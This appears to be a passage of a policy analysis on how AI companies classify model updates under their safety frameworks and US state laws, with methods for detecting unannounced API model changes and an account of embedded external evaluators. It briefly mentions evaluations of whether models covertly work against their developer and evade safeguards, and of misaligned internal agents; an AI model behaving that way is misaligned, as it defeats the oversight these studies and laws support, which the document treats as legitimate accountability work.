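Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, the first such plan from a major AI company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company considers best practice, even where that exceeds or differs from the law.

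Whether California requires a report on a Claude update therefore depends on the test in Anthropic's compliance framework, not on the scaling policy's "significantly more capable" standard. When Anthropic announced the new framework, it described the risk tiers, mitigations, security and incident response, but not the test for a substantial modification. It has also proposed a federal rule under which companies would update system cards when they substantially modify a model, but it did not define the term there either. On its Transparency Hub in July 2026, Anthropic promised a card or addendum "with each new model family release". Read literally, that would leave out a point release within a family, which California's law could cover. In practice, Anthropic has gone further, publishing an addendum for Opus 4.1.

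The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation, none of which has its own threshold in the scaling policy. An update that mainly improved a model's hacking ability could therefore matter much more under the compliance framework.

Gallagher, the main critic of the arrangement, argues that the compliance framework is much thinner than the scaling policy and defines risk tiers without attaching binding mitigations to them, so only the vague promises are enforceable. GovAI's analysis of version 3.0 of the scaling policy mentions the separate compliance framework only in a footnote, without criticism, although one GovAI researcher has tentatively welcomed Google's use of a single document.

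Gallagher is right about the incentive, but a single document would not have prevented the change the article most objects to, Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause. Anthropic published its reasons, and SB 53 would have allowed the same change to a statutory framework, with a justification within 30 days. A single document might also have made Anthropic more cautious about what it promised. The clearer drawback of separate documents is that missing a deadline in the scaling policy, such as the one for a Risk Report, does not breach a statutory framework.

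The scaling policy still has some legal weight. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. If Anthropic knowingly made a false claim that it had followed its scaling policy, the Attorney General could take action.

### OpenAI's and Google's frameworks under the law

OpenAI made the same split in May 2026, with the Frontier Governance Framework as its statutory framework. The framework treats OpenAI's Model Reports as the transparency reports that California requires, but it does not say when a model counts as substantially modified. Its closest rule covers updating a Model Report after a material change in capabilities, and applies only to models subject to the EU's AI Act. In practice, these are probably the same models that California's law covers, so OpenAI could argue that the rule also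 defines substantial modification under that law. Stating the definition explicitly would be safer, since OpenAI must describe its method.

The split also affects complaints like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, which relied on a specific requirement in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework promises "appropriate" mitigations in proportion to the risk, so a critic would now find it harder to show that the same facts breach the statutory framework.

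Google appears to use one document for both its own safety commitments and its compliance with state law. If so, its two-part test for a material capability change is also its legal test, and skipping the check on an updated model could break the law as well as Google's own promise. But Google hasn't set a number for "material", so it has some discretion over which changes count.

### One update under two rules

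A hypothetical company sells a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It follows the wording of Anthropic's scaling policy, version 3.4. In its separate statutory framework, it treats a version as substantially modified if the change could move the model to a higher risk tier in any category, including cyberattacks. Last month it published a risk analysis of a stronger model that only its staff use.

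The company now uses 10²⁵ operations to train the public model on security work. The model's success rate on simulated network attacks rises from 50% to 75%, but its score on a general index rises by only one point.

For California, the classifier asks three questions in order:

1. Is it a frontier model? Yes, because the total is now 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.
2. Is the company deploying it? Yes, to paying customers.
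3. Has the company substantially modified it? Yes, because the gain in hacking could move it to a higher tier. The company must publish a report by release day.

Under the scaling policy, the company compares the update with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed. Because these include the stronger internal model, the update is not significantly more capable than all of them, and the policy does not require an off-cycle analysis.

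Other updates give the opposite result.

| Update | California transparency report | Off-cycle analysis under version 3.4's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Public model becomes much better at hacking | Due by release | Not due |
| Internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any analysed model | Not due, but the state gets a confidential summary of internal risks, normally every three months | Due within 30 days of the company's determination |
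| Distilled model, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, is significantly more capable than every analysed model | Probably not due, because it is below the compute threshold | Due on release |

The first answer depends on how the company defined a substantial modification. If it had defined it as a large gain in general ability, neither rule would have required a report.

Google's February 2026 update to Gemini 3 Deep Think raises a similar problem. The doubled score on ARC-AGI-2 looked like a material increase in performance under the framework then in force, but California's reporting requirement depended on whether Google had deployed a new or substantially modified model. If Deep Think ran on unchanged Gemini 3 Pro weights for longer, Google could say that it had not modified the model. If it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Gallagher suspects, and that model exceeded 10²⁶ operations, the report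 was due on 12 February, a week before Google published the card.

### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Gallagher groups the two laws together because both require companies to follow their published frameworks but let the companies decide what the frameworks say and check their own compliance.

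Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). California's legislature had considered a similar requirement that would have started in 2030, but dropped it in response to opposition to the bill.

| Law | What a modified model can trigger | Deadline | Penalty or outside check | Who interprets the trigger |
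|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Transparency report, if the change is substantial | By release | Up to $1 million per violation | The developer first, then a court if the Attorney General sues |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident report, if the update leads to a critical safety incident | 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation | The developer first |
| Illinois SB 315 | Review as part of the annual audit | Yearly from 2028 | Independent audit | The developer first, then potentially the auditor |

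California's reporting trigger might not apply in the other two states, because similar laws can use the same words differently.

The Illinois audits could become the best legal check on small updates, depending on what auditors examine. A company that updates a model every six weeks makes eight or nine classification decisions a year. An auditor who saw only the published reports would miss every update the company had judged too small to report. A log of all releases, with the baseline and the reason for each decision, would let the auditor look for mistakes. Auditors may have no agreed method for this. Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade blog, noted before the law was signed that the audit requirement had no standardised methodology.

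### The risk of federal pre-emption

Congress could override these laws. According to Gallagher, on 20 March 2026 the White House recommended legislation that would pre-empt state AI laws without creating federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, so the duty to report on modified models could end even if California doesn't change its law.

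Anthropic argued in June 2026 that Congress should pre-empt state law only if it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the measures Anthropic proposes, and then only for the functions that regime covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the state laws could serve as a blueprint for federal law. It found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. A federal law based on those might keep the reporting duty and still let each company decide which modifications count.

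The states were still going ahead in late 2026. By November, New York had opened registration for the developers its law will cover.

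## Checking a company's classification from outside

Until Illinois starts requiring independent audits of large developers in 2028, an outsider who doubts that an update was too small to reassess has to rely mostly on public evidence. The easiest approach is to establish that the model changed, compare the change with the company's own test for reassessment, and then look for the document the company should have produced in response.

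### Establishing that the model changed

Programmers who use a model through its API, the interface that lets other software send it requests, can usually choose between a dated or numbered version and a general name that leads to the newest one. A new date is good evidence that the weights changed. An unchanged date is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because the company can still alter the filters and standing instructions around the model. A checker should therefore record the version name, settings and date of every test, and keep a copy of the release notes.

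Statistical tests can reveal changes that nobody announced. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a comparison between two samples of text:

1. Choose a set of prompts and fix the settings, including the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary.
2. Collect several answers to each prompt from the earlier version, and the same number from the current one.
3. Measure how similar the answers are within each sample and between the two samples. Add the two averages from within the samples and subtract twice the average between them.
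4. Mix the answers together, divide them at random into two groups and repeat the calculation. Do this many times.
5. Report a change if fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a result at least as large as the real one.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.62 among the old answers, 0.60 among the new ones and 0.55 between the two samples. The result is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55, or 0.12. If only 12 of 1,000 random divisions reach 0.12, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, so the tester reports a change.

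The test has a false alarm rate of 5%. With an average of ten answers per prompt, its median chance of detecting a distortion, such as compression of the model, was 77.4% across the range tested. The researchers tried it on 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models in 2024, and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from Meta's released weights.

They could make that comparison because anyone can download Llama and run an authentic copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also compares a service with a local copy. Nobody outside the companies can do this for Claude or Gemini, so a checker has to collect the reference answers before the update. The checker should also buy access directly from the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same equality test to three unofficial resellers and found that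 one reseller's answers under the names GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed measurably from the official models' answers. It also warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

Continuous monitoring needs a stricter alarm threshold, because a daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a change only when its measure is at least 12 standard deviations above its running average and also exceeds a fixed minimum. It requests a single token, a word or part of a word, and records the probabilities the model assigns to the possible choices. The method is cheap, and averaging over repeated requests removes enough random variation for it to detect one step of fine-tuning.

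The study tested three methods on small changes to models and scored each by the chance that it ranked a changed model above an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probability tracking scored 0.915, a test based on algebra questions scored 0.878, and the equality test scored 0.670. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so probability tracking's advantage over the algebra test is uncertain. The equality test looks much weaker here than in the 2024 study, probably because the changes were smaller.

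The researchers found 37 suspected changes in real services, at 29 access points run by seven providers. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights, so the study offers little evidence about how often the companies covered here change their own models without notice.

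Probability tracking also depends on the provider disclosing the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by finding prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two next tokens. At a low temperature, even a tiny change to the model can switch its usual answer to such a prompt. The method needs only the model's ordinary output. It performed about as well as methods that need probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best output-only method.

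A positive result alone does not show that a company should have reassessed its model. None of the three companies would reassess after one step of fine-tuning, and the tests do not measure whether a changed model is more dangerous. The tests can also miss an important update. If a company connects unchanged weights to a powerful new tool, prompts sent without the tool will produce the same answers as before.

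### Comparing the change with the company's wording

The checker next needs the framework that was in force on the release date, the baseline it specifies, and scores for both versions on the same tests at the same settings. Tests of hacking, biology and research ability matter more than a general index, and a drop in refusals is worth checking separately. Public scores rarely come with enough detail to rule out noise, so running both versions on the same few hundred tasks may be more useful than collecting many published results.

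| Framework | What an outsider can compare | What the outsider usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Scores of the update and of every model with a public risk analysis | The size of gain that Anthropic considers significant |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Results in the last system card and the descriptions of High and Critical | The probability that counts as "plausible", and the assumptions behind the existing safeguards |
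| Google, version 3.1 | Scores of the update and of models with earlier cards | The last checkpoint that Google fully assessed, and whether it ran the optional danger tests |

Comparison with the company's wording can work well when that wording is specific. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, made such a comparison for Anthropic's automated research threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the confidential version of its report on Anthropic. From the public version and the policy, Cotra concluded on 6 November 2026 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written in a stock market filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and four days after Cotra's post it announced that it had.

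The announcement relied on forecasts, so it did not fully confirm Cotra's reading, but both at least concerned the same number, measured against a stated period.

### Looking for the document that should exist

On release day, an outside checker can look for a system card, model card or addendum and save a dated copy. California's law requires a report by that day if it covers the model and the update is a substantial modification. For an Anthropic model, the checker can also look in the next Risk Report, allowing for the 30 days between its coverage date and publication. A Model Report for the European AI Office will not help, because the public sees at most a summary.

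If a document is missing, the company may have judged the update too small, relied on an exemption for trusted testers, fallen behind schedule or never considered whether to reassess. Usually only the company can say which, so the checker should ask it to name the baseline, the version it tested and the tests it ran. In the disputes over Gemini and GPT-4.1, the companies' answers to journalists and campaigners became the main public record of their reasoning. The checker can then complain to the AI Office or the California Attorney General, but has no right to see what they find.

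### METR's access at Anthropic

A few outsiders can see much more. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give METR staff "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six have company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

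METR had already started a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it published the results on 5 November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR interviewed researchers and received internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

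METR also read the private version of the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic was less certain than in the public one. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

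Anthropic's threshold was 2, and the gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models covered by the report posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report gave readers a clear "not yet", although Anthropic's own analysts considered it a close call.

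METR estimated more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. On the composite benchmark METR used, progress after October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

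Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could share their main conclusions, list what they could not discuss, and say where a redaction mattered. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

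That is a real danger if the evidence consists of methods for speeding up AI research. METR's freedom to report where redactions mattered is a valuable protection, but the public has to trust METR on the points that matter most. An outside review can still change what a company publishes. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with METR's updated review.

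### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, describes a narrower arrangement with four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports |
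| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | One report, with no results on models used only internally |

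Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

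Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot that begins in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides requests for more access. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

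Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. The terms support that criticism, but they also give the public more information than most earlier outside tests did about what the assessors could not see.

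Google took part in a shorter exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR looked at the danger from misaligned agents inside the companies, not at how Google classifies its releases.

### Whether evaluators can review a "minor" update

None of the tasks announced for OpenAI's four assessors is to review whether the Preparedness Framework applies to an update. Transluce can examine documents on the company's safety reasoning and might come across a decision about this, but OpenAI controls any further access. If an employee told Apollo that a team had released an update without asking whether the framework covered it, Apollo could not publish the claim on the employee's word alone.

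METR is better placed at Anthropic, because its staff can use internal tools and might notice an update that looked larger than the company had assumed. METR can publish its disagreement, subject to redactions, but Anthropic has not announced that METR can reopen the decision or require an off-cycle analysis.

The closest precedent is from 2025, when Anthropic argued in a pilot report on sabotage that its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. This was effectively a rule for which later models did not need a new analysis. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the report with access to an unredacted draft. An outside evaluator could review the wording of an update test in the same way, without inspecting every release. This would fit existing arrangements more easily than a right to approve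 individual decisions.

### What the scorecards measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, compares the companies more broadly. An independent panel used public evidence and information the companies supplied to grade them on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0, Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key commitments.

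These grades are a poor guide to a particular update. If the six areas counted equally, a fall from B to C in one area would lower the overall score by 0.17, less than half the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

Companies can also leave out details in their own answers. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI gave a single description of the versions of o3 it had shared with outside assessors, although METR had tested only earlier checkpoints.

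The companies have said little in public about the grades. After the December 2025 edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that it would keep improving safety and governance "at pace with capabilities", according to a Reuters report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) republished. OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond. The statement does not address the grading method, but a company could fairly object that the institute campaigns on AI risk as well as grading developers.

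Stanford's transparency index is narrower and easier to check because it scores companies' disclosures one indicator at a time. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero on the indicator for how it acquired its training data, even though the system card for o3 and o4-mini lists public information, partners and users as sources. A similar indicator for updates could cover whether the company named the baseline and explained its classification. A checker could score that from the release documents alone.

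### What remains invisible

Internal models are the largest gap in what outsiders can see. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR found it useful to know the day most employees gained access, since that date places the model on the same timeline as public releases. Outsiders normally have no such date. Omitting internal models can also change the apparent pace of progress. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up on Anthropic's composite benchmark from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider who compares only public models may therefore call an update small because the stronger model is still internal.

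Tests of the released model also come too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the breach of Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which prompting the model cannot reveal. Even insiders can miss faults in these, as Anthropic did for eleven months with the classifiers that should have covered its contractors.

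Outsiders also cannot tell from the public record whether a company ran a check without publishing it or ran no check at all. They can sometimes prove that a model changed and that no document appeared, but to prove that nobody checked, they need the company's records or an employee willing to describe them.
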